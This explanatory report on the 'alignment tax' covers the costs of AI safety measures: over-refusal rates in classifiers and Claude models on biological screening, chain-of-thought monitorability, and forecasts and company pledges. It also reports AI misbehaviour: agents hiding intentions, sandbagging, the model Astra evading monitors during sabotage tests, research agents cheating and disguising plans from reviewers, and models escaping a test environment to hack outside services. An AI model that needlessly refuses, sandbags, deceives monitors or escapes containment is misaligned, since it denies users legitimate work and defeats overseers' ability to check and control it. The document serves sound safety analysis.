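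The average tax across all users hides a much higher tax on some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA. A chemist with difficult questions would have found the product far worse than the average customer did. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came from a lack of understanding and that better models could reduce them further, though this would take more computing power.

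Needless refusals also matter more for agents, because their tasks take many steps. If an agent had an independent 0.05% chance of refusing needlessly at each step, it would do so at least once in 39% of 1,000-step tasks. At 0.38% per step, that would rise to 98%. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because they cluster around certain subjects. An agent that books flights may never refuse needlessly, while one that works in a biology laboratory may do so often.

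Tests of more recent models show how large that clustering can be. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave Claude models a set of biological sequences, some of them toxins, and had the models screen them for danger:

| Model | Harmless sequences it refused to assess | Toxins it refused to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

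Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Two models from the same company can therefore differ widely in how often they refuse harmless work while being about equally cautious with dangerous material. Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but it also let every toxin through, so its lack of refusals doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. Because the task was to find toxins, even a refusal to assess a toxin leaves the user's job undone. These refusals may come from a model's training or from a classifier around it, but the effect on the user is the same.

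### The price of readable reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought can help its developer catch bad behaviour early. For example, a model that plans to cheat on a programming task may write the plan down before carrying it out. OpenAI uses the word "monitorability" for how well an observer, usually another AI model, can predict a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. Keeping the chain of thought useful for this purpose means giving something up. OpenAI calls this loss the "monitorability tax", but its researchers have used the term for more than one kind of loss.

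In its earliest use, the tax is a training method that the developer gives up. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes training in which an agent lost reward if a monitor saw cheating in its chain of thought. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much they kept cheating and hid their intentions. The paper concludes that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. They would then lose the early improvement, and nobody has a good estimate of how large that loss would be in a big commercial model.

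OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term for two costs that are easier to measure. The researchers trained a family of models whose original training varied about a hundredfold in computing power. They gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. At equal ability, a small model that thought for a long time was easier to monitor than a large one that thought briefly, because the large model could do more of its thinking without writing it down.

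Suppose a large model scores 70 after brief thought, and a small model also scores 70 if it thinks for much longer. Using the small model makes monitoring easier but takes more computing power, and that extra computing power is one measure of the tax. If the large model might score 72 with as much computing power as the small one used, the 2-point difference is another measure. These scores are invented, but OpenAI describes the real loss of ability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. The tax has no single percentage because it depends on which models and levels of effort a developer compares.

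This evidence is preliminary. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, perhaps by chance. The tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which may matter more to a customer than computing power.

Monitors also need computing power, and they detect more when they are larger or reason for longer. OpenAI also got better results by asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done and then reading the new chain of thought. A developer could save these questions for cases that look suspicious, as Anthropic does with its compute-intensive classifier.

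Ordinary reinforcement learning could have made the tax much larger by teaching models to reason in ways that monitors can't follow. This did not happen in two of OpenAI's large training runs, where monitorability rose early on and then stayed roughly level. The company cautions that much larger runs could turn out differently.

In one test from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's results, monitors did seem to get worse late in a training run at detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The team later traced this to noise. They had tested the model on each problem 30 times with an incentive to do badly and 30 times without one, and kept the problems on which it did worse with the incentive. By late in the run the model was hardly sandbagging, so most of those differences were due to chance and there was little sandbagging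 for the monitor to detect.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* by using one part of the data to choose problems and the rest to score the monitor. Too few valid problems then remained in the late stages to report a score. This removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability held up.

The evidence from smaller models is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent link between how capable a model is and how easy it is to monitor. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on instruction-following made it highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance. Developers therefore can't count on more capable models having readable reasoning, and may sometimes have to give up some capability to get it.

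### What the measurements leave out

The table brings the main results together. "Performance" includes the extra computing power needed to run a model, as in Leike's scheme.

| What the developer did | Baseline | Cost | Kind of tax | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a prompt of model conversations before each request | Same model without the prompt | Lower coding scores for small models, higher for large ones; small loss on Lambada | Performance, negative for large models on coding | 2021 |
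| RLHF on GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 | 14 to 21 points on reading and translation | Performance | 2022 |
| The same with original training text mixed in | GPT-3 | 4 to 5 points on SQuADv2 and translation, 12 on DROP | Performance | 2022 |
| Final training runs for InstructGPT | GPT-3's original training | 1.8% more computing power | Development | 2022 |
| RLHF on Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters | Same models before RLHF | Higher scores without worked examples, no change with them | Performance, zero or negative | 2022 |
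| Safety training on s1.1-32B | Same model before safety training | 31 points with DirectRefusal, 7 with SafeChain | Performance | 2025 |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Claude without classifiers | 23.7% more computing power, 0.38 points more needless refusals | Performance | 2025 |
| Small model with long reasoning | Large model with brief reasoning | More computing power for similar ability | Performance | 2025 |
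| Second version of the classifiers | Claude without classifiers | About 1% more computing power, 0.05% of harmless requests refused | Performance | 2026 |

No one had independently verified that the systems in these studies were aligned. The studies measure the tax on making a model more helpful, more likely to refuse or easier to monitor, not the tax on intent alignment. InstructGPT, for example, produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when users explicitly asked for it, and Ouyang and colleagues considered its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation. The 1.8% is therefore the tax on making a model follow instructions better, including harmful ones.

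Some of the small taxes may reflect shallow changes. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that post-training often alters a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. The evidence fits this in some models but doesn't establish it as a general rule. If the hypothesis holds, it would explain why companies can add refusals with so little tax, and those small taxes would be a poor guide to the tax on changing a model's aims.

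The measurements can also overstate the tax. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, and Bai and colleagues warn that this can make tests with a rigid format misleading, because the permitted answers may all differ from what the model would naturally write. A model may score lower on such a test without being any less useful to the people who talk to it.

Outsiders can measure much less in the newest commercial models. Anyone with access can count refusals, as *BioFirewall* does, but repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment requires a copy of the model from before its safety training, which companies that keep their models private don't release. The companies could run the comparison themselves, but it still wouldn't measure the alignment tax of methods they had decided not to use, such as training on the chain of thought.

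## Can the tax stay small as systems become more capable?

Measurements on existing models can't settle this question. A safety measure that adds 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0 might add 1% to the cost of a far more capable system, or it might not work on that system at all. The answer depends on what makes alignment costly and whether that grows as systems become more capable.

### Christiano and Wei Dai on complexity

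Wei Dai, a cryptographer, questioned Christiano's general recipe for alignment. He accepted that efficient aligned systems are almost certainly possible, but doubted that anyone could build one as cheaply as an unaligned system. An AI that makes paperclips can have a very simple goal, while an aligned AI needs some way of working out what people value, or a human controller at its core. Either makes the system more complex, and Dai argued that more complex systems cost more to design, code, maintain and secure.

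These costs may grow at different rates. Developers can write much of the code once and reuse it, so the code's share of spending should fall as projects get bigger, as Christiano hoped. Maintenance costs recur with every new version, because developers must check that the revision hasn't disturbed values they can't fully write down. Security could get harder as AI improves, since human controllers can be manipulated and attackers will have better AI too.

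Christiano answered that he hoped to keep the extra work sublinear, not to eliminate it. He also thought an aligned AI needed to understand much less about human values than Dai assumed. The two argued over a deliberately extreme example, in which an AI puts a group of people somewhere secure with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. The AI has to understand what it means to keep people safe and in control, but it doesn't have to settle deep ethical questions. If that is enough, alignment adds little complexity to the AI, because the people do the difficult thinking.

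Dai thought that protecting the people would be hard, because other AI systems would have a strong reason to attack them, for instance by sending manipulative messages. Christiano replied that guarding them seemed no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on outside messages. Dai answered that an AI can copy itself, check the copies against one another and move to hardware that is harder to attack, while people in a box can do none of this. Refusing messages also works only for people who can cut themselves off for a century. It helps a company or government less if it has to read messages and make deals while its rivals' AI systems try to manipulate it.

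Dai also expected aligned systems to lose time, because they might have to wait for humans to think before improving themselves or merging with other AIs, while unaligned systems go ahead. The faster AI becomes, the further an aligned system would fall behind with each day of waiting. Another participant pointed out that an unaligned AI may also have complicated goals that take a long time to work out, so it may not always be quicker.

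Christiano's definition of alignment excludes some of these problems. He wrote that a window is benign but won't protect anyone from seeing something that drives them mad. Likewise, an AI can try to do what its owner wants and still fail to protect the owner from manipulation. The alignment tax then doesn't include the cost of this protection, but an owner who needs the protection to compete must still bear that cost.

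He conceded that hard problems after alignment would make his research less valuable, because a world that can't coordinate might be ruined even if its AI is aligned. He tried to bound the size of this effect with a rough model. P₁ is the chance that the world learns to coordinate before it builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and P₂ is the chance that it does so before the next danger of that kind. Solving alignment is worth 1 − P₁ if no such danger follows and P₂ − P₁ if one does. With P₁ at 20% and P₂ at 60%, a later danger lowers the value from 80% to 40%.

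Christiano argued that the value of solving alignment would fall by at most half. This assumes that a world that had not learned to coordinate before AI has at least an even chance of learning to before the next danger. Dai thought an even chance was far too high. If the chance is one in four, P₂ is only 40%, and solving alignment keeps a quarter of its value.

Christiano conceded that his own programme had little chance without new abstractions, and he named an obstacle that might be insurmountable. Some algorithms build a model of a person's judgement and then search for the output that scores best, for instance by predicting how a person would rate each possible translation. A strong enough search would probably find text that exploits flaws in the model instead of a good translation. He wrote that his most ambitious goal is impossible if nobody can align such an algorithm while keeping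 the tax small.

Christiano still expected each programme to produce a clear answer, either a method that works or an argument explaining why the design resists alignment. Dai expected many "messy" reasons for extra cost and no single proof, which would leave regulators without the specific warning Christiano hoped to give them.

So far, the obstacles look more like Dai's description than Christiano's. Researchers have traced the losses to separate causes, such as forgetting and badly matched training examples, and have dealt with them one at a time. But several of the losses have turned out to be small or have shrunk quickly, which favours Christiano. Both men were mainly worried about systems whose work people can no longer check, so this evidence doesn't settle their disagreement.

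### Precautions that get more expensive

Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate on Arbital gives a minimum for the extra time that safety adds to a project, and caps that minimum at two years. Two years is 50% of a four-year project but only 20% of a ten-year one. The actual tax may not fall in this way, because some of the precautions behind the estimate become more demanding as AI improves.

One safety measure is to limit how far the AI may improve itself. The careful project's programmers then have to build by hand what the reckless project's AI can build on its own. This puts the careful project at a small disadvantage if the AI is a poor programmer and a large one if it programs better than the staff.

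Human approval has the same problem. If a person takes an hour to approve a plan that the AI needs a month to carry out, approval adds about 0.1% to the total time. If the AI needs an hour, approval doubles the total time, and if it needs a minute, the job takes 61 times as long. Developers can avoid this by having the AI ask for approval less often, but then they have to trust it to recognize which decisions are important.

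Yudkowsky thought alignment could be easy in theory and still make a system take 50% longer to build, since any software team needs extra time when a new feature has to work on its first run in conditions nobody can fully test. OpenAI cut the time it spent aligning language models from nine months to three, which shows that developers can save much of this extra time by reusing earlier work. But this is weaker evidence about systems that must work on their first run, because OpenAI could release a flawed model and correct it later.

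Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument in October 2021, in a post that LessWrong lists as further reading on the tax. He compared safety decisions to a dial, with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. He argued that every realistic AI project will have such dials:

- Testing a system before release uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next system.
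- A system that waits for people to understand its plans works more slowly.
- Access to money, computers and the open internet makes a system more useful, and makes any failure of alignment harder to contain.
- A system that is cautious about laws and customs will pass up some actions that would have been very good.

Byrnes therefore thought a safety proposal should not be rejected just because it involves a trade-off. He would reject a proposal if its safe system could never match an unsafe one, even with more time and money, and was also too weak to help with safety research on more advanced AI. For other proposals, he wanted the tax to be as low as possible.

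This is a strong case that the tax won't be exactly zero, but it doesn't show that the tax will grow, because the sacrifice needed for a given level of safety can shrink. Anthropic's second set of classifiers, for example, gave more protection than the first and used much less computing power. Byrnes also acknowledged that turning a dial towards safety can help a product at first, since some testing teaches the developers how their system works and only further testing is a sacrifice.

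### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024) is more optimistic. It proposes that researchers look for techniques that make a system more capable because they make it aligned. Even a company that did not care about safety would have to adopt such a technique to stay competitive, so nobody would need to persuade or regulate it.

RLHF is the post's main example. It made GPT-4 far more useful than the raw model, and the leading companies all adopted it, probably for commercial reasons. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Their opinion isn't evidence about how large the tax will be.

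Another example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning and not just for the final answer. The post credits this with the gains of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, including a fourfold improvement on a difficult jailbreak test. But OpenAI later found that penalizing signs of cheating in an agent's chain of thought helped only in moderation, and that too much taught the agent to hide its intentions. A technique's tax can therefore go from negative to positive as developers rely on it more.

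The most ambitious suggestion is to build something like human empathy into AI, so that a system automatically considers how its decisions affect others. People might prefer to work with an AI they could trust, and the same feature might keep a superintelligence from harming them. The post calls the general idea speculative and gives no measurement of an AI that works this way.

Commenters objected that much of the negative tax depends on the choice of baseline. One argued that many users would probably find a model more capable if the people rating its answers rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. Measured against that model, the harmlessness part of RLHF would have a positive tax, even though RLHF as a whole makes a raw model more useful.

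Suppose a company's model needs three months of testing to be safe. The model would earn $90 million with no testing, $100 million after one month and $96 million after three. A company that ignored alignment would still test for one month, because that earns the most. The safe version earns $4 million less than that company's product. The tax looks negative if we instead compare the safe version with an untested one, because the safe version earns $6 million more.

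A negative tax is therefore hard to sustain. Once developers know about an alignment technique that is also profitable, it will become part of the unaligned baseline. The tax then includes only the remaining safety work, which has a cost. Alignment researchers can still do a lot of good by discovering profitable techniques, because everyone's systems then become safer, but the tax on the remaining work may stay the same.

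Another commenter pointed out that alignment research might on average make AI more useful even if the easiest safe version of a transformative AI remains harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. The post's defenders agreed, and replied that this was why techniques powerful enough to make safe AI the easier option would be so valuable. They had not identified such a technique, and the post itself admits that developers would still face choices between a little more performance and a little more alignment.

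### A tax that peaks midway

Each of these views can be right about a different stage of a technology. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the tax as a function of capability. Some safety problems have a lasting solution. Builders, for example, still use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than before. Other problems, such as computer security, continue for as long as the technology changes. Many are a mixture. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals but always add a small overhead.

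Cotton-Barratt measures the tax as total investment in safety divided by total investment in capability, counting research in both. He expects this ratio to peak at an intermediate stage, when the technology is already dangerous and someone still has to pay for the research that makes it safe. Weaker technology needs little protection. Once the technology is mature, researchers have nothing general left to discover, so developers pay only for known precautions.

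The figures below are invented to illustrate such a curve. Each row gives total spending up to that point, in billions of dollars.

| Spending on capability | Spending needed on safety | Tax so far | Tax on spending since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 4% |

An industry that always spends 10% as much on safety as on capability has enough safety in every row but one. At $10 billion of capability spending, it has spent $1 billion on safety, twice what it needs, and its record so far suggests that 10% is generous. At $100 billion, it has spent $10 billion on safety but needs $30 billion. It would have to stop spending on capability until it had spent the other $20 billion on safety, or continue without enough protection.

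Paying more from the start would lower the peak rate only slightly. Developers who pay 30% throughout will have paid enough by the time spending reaches $100 billion, but so will those who pay 5% on the first $10 billion and 33% on the next $90 billion. The difference is small because most of the spending comes in the later period. Starting early might save time, since some research takes years whatever its budget. But it can't help with research that is impossible until more capable systems exist, and Cotton-Barratt thinks some safety work may be of that kind.

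He lists four features that affect how hard it is to coordinate on enough safety. He guesses that the most important is the height of the peak, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains in the long run. Christiano's sublinear criterion tests only the last. A method could satisfy it and still need more spending at the peak than any company or government would accept.

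A sudden peak in the tax is especially hard to manage if capability comes in jumps. If one breakthrough raises the safety requirement from $5 billion to $25 billion, almost all new work has to go into safety for a while, even though the average tax over the technology's whole history may still look moderate.

Safety is also a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing a separate curve for each level of risk, to show how much risk would remain if the world paid a given tax. The curves lie close together for a well-understood technology, because a little extra redundancy makes it much safer, but they may lie far apart for AI. The $30 billion in the table might be $3 billion or $300 billion, and developers may not find out which until they have spent it.

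Cotton-Barratt announced a sequel on AI in which he would argue that the peak probably comes when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, researchers have so far measured the tax only before its peak, and low measurements are weak evidence of how high that peak will be. His model doesn't prove that AI will follow such a curve. He notes that there might be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work before developers finish making the technology efficient.

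### Astra and the cost of monitoring

A recent model gives some evidence about how the tax changes as capability grows. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there.

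The decline seems substantial. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Shorter answers therefore can't fully explain the decline, since Astra is harder to monitor even when it writes as much as Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model deliberately did badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

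These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, rather than how it tends to behave. On more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, the two findings are not independent, because a model that writes down fewer incriminating thoughts could get fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI also reports better results in realistic browsing and workplace tests, where an observer can see harmful actions directly, so some of the improvement is probably real.

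OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's request involves tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. If a monitor has to read everything a model does, the compute it needs grows with the model's work and doesn't become a smaller share of the total. A first check that uses less compute could reduce this, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, but only if suspicious behaviour still leaves signs that the check can find.

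The tax could also rise because the unaligned baseline improves. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, networks that run through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

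A company that insisted on readable reasoning would then have to give up an efficient design that its rivals use. Its tax would rise even though its own methods cost no more than before. Kokotajlo warned OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead efforts towards an industry standard.

Astra is only one model, so it doesn't establish a trend or show that capable models must be hard to monitor. It does weaken the hope raised by OpenAI's earlier results, in which monitorability stayed roughly level during two large training runs. A model can behave better while being harder to monitor, and its developer then needs another way to check whether the behaviour is really better.

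### Automating the research

The best hope for lowering the development tax is for AI to do more of the work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment progress is limited by human researchers, who have more promising ideas than time to test them. Their AI agents outperformed people on one open problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton introduced an agent in *A3* that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help.

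A larger test followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten problems, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, and a small open model that had each one. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, checked the model's score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

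The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a separate test whose score the agents had not tried to improve, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

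Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Still, running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors that train the models.

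The agents' methods probably had a performance tax as well. Anthropic describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities, but the check for this was weak. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten problems, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The results share the same questions and some share a model, so the real odds are less extreme, but a real loss is still the likelier explanation.

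Another experiment bears more directly on whether the tax stays small, because the model being trained was slightly more capable than the one training it. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best method needed only about 2,400 examples.

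This is a promising sign that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was trying to improve the same score the experiment used to judge it, and the early model had already received some alignment training. The gap in capability was also small. Repeating the process over many generations would require each system to be able to align the next, including at the stage where Cotton-Barratt expects the peak.

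### When checking becomes the main cost

Automation can lower the cost of alignment and still raise the tax, because it also makes capability research cheaper. Take a developer whose capability research costs 100 and whose alignment research costs 10, of which 2 pays for human checking. AI then speeds up everything except the checking:

| Speed-up | Capability research | Alignment work done by AI | Human checking | Alignment as a share of capability research |
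|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 times | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 28% |
| 100 times | 1 | 0.08 | 2 | 208% |

The cost of alignment falls from 10 to about 2, but its share rises twentyfold, and almost all of the remaining cost is checking. The real increase would be smaller, because computing power doesn't become free when AI replaces researchers, and people have to check some capability research too. But the numbers can also represent time. A company that needs two months to check a system will fall behind a rival that produces a new one every month and skips the checks.

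Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research because its results are usually easier to measure. Chen and colleagues worry about this difference. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so testing ideas for preventing them would take far longer. The researchers think alignment might keep improving, but more slowly than capability.

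Their agents' work also needed checking, because 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 of those cases the agent reran the same method to try to get a luckier score, and in others it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from a cheating method. A cheating rate of 2.4% is manageable when a hidden test can expose a false success, but the reviewer was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8. If the two copies share a blind spot, the reviewer will miss the mistakes that the researcher is most likely to make.

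Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect the problem to be much worse for research without a clear test (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next one is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous system even if the AIs doing the research are not secretly working against their developers.

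One reason is that nobody can directly measure whether an AI would cause a catastrophe, since a developer can't give a possibly dangerous system the opportunity and see what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply for the real system. People are bad at some of these judgements, so an AI trained on human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

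The other reason is that many pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Imagine three tests for a scheming model, meaning one that pursues a hidden goal. Each test misses one schemer in five, and an honest model always passes. Before the tests, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. If the tests' misses are independent, all three miss a schemer only 0.8% of the time, and a model that passes them all has about a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the tests share a weakness and miss the same schemers, all three miss a schemer 20% of the time, and the chance is about 2.2%. A developer that wrongly assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 20, even if it reports every test correctly.

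Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI also share the same training. These copies may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that names a file "scheming_test", which lets the model being examined detect the test. An AI can also produce so much research that people can't trace how one result depends on another.

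In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may not happen in time for alignment, because a mistaken assessment can lead a company to deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake. They see two possible remedies. Researchers could train AI on tasks that people can judge and hope it does equally well on tasks they can't, or they could break hard judgements into parts that are easier to check. Neither remedy yet deals well with pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw.

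*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful, because AI could also do a huge amount of work on methods of checking. Automated researchers could test ways of overseeing other systems, study how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and improve tools for looking inside a model. In the example above, if AI made checking ten times cheaper along with everything else, alignment would still cost 10% as much as capability research.

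Researchers can measure the results of some of this work, for instance by planting errors in papers and counting how many an AI reviewer finds. A better score would be good evidence that the reviewer catches the kinds of errors people know how to plant, but weaker evidence that it catches the unfamiliar mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. How much human checking developers can safely give up depends on how common those unfamiliar mistakes are.

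## Have AI companies paid the tax without being made to?

Thorough checking takes time that a company may not want to give up. In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, forecast how much money and time companies would give up for alignment. Their forecasts can now be compared with four years of pledges, pauses and delayed releases.

### Two forecasts from 2022

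In a Slack conversation that Conjecture published, Christiano said he expected alignment to take 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If they looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In his median "doomy" case he expected a delay of one to two years, and he thought longer delays would face institutional, political and social obstacles.

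Alfour expected alignment to get 1–5% of investment. He agreed with Christiano about the delays, largely because the leading companies were themselves worried. He was mainly pessimistic about what the money would buy, since funders find it very hard to tell useful alignment work from useless work. He added that it is hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident.

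Christiano predicted that Alfour would decide that most of any large total wasn't real alignment work. Alfour agreed that this was his point, so the two percentages partly measure different things. Leike's guess of 5–20% for InstructGPT falls within Christiano's range, but the share could be close to zero on a strict count that excludes work customers would have paid for anyway.

They also disagreed about what would make companies slow down. Christiano hoped for laboratory experiments in which an AI behaves well until it can overpower a weak overseer, together with tests showing that a real system had some chance of carrying out a coup. He thought this would persuade OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepMind and Meta. Alfour expected people to dismiss the experiments as artificial. He also doubted that people would have failed coup attempts in the real world to learn from, because an AI would wait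 until it was likely to succeed.

### Pledges of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised at least 20% of the computing power it had secured to safety research. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Within a year, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that its total never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation, as summarized by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

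The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023. On the second reading, it would have promised safety research 5 units a year. If its total then grew to 300 units, those 5 units would be only 1.7% of the total. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% could therefore be consistent with the second reading, if it is a share of a later, larger total. Fortune's account is harder to reconcile with the promise, because its sources compared the team's budget with the promised amount. OpenAI later described the promise as one to safety research in general, so work by other teams may count towards it.

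The promised share was within Christiano's range, and the reported share was within Alfour's. But both shares were for one team, Superalignment, while both men were forecasting the total.

Anthropic hasn't given a figure that would settle the matter either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That fraction includes informing the public and arguing for regulation, so it covers much more than alignment.

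### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to accept delays instead of committing computing power. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

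The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. For example, the research organization RAND described its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

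Anthropic had managed to introduce the safeguards for the level it had already reached. It did so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a manageable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other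 circumstances.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case most of the race models examine. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is close to the first premise of Christiano's argument about coordination. Anthropic accepted a moderate burden alone but won't promise to accept a large one unless others do. This testimony comes from a company that benefits from looser terms, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers go ahead, has not yet arisen. Still, the policy would be odd for a company that expected the burden of alignment to stay small.

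### Pauses and held-back models in 2026

Neither pledge was a good guide to what the companies did next. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume.

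On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

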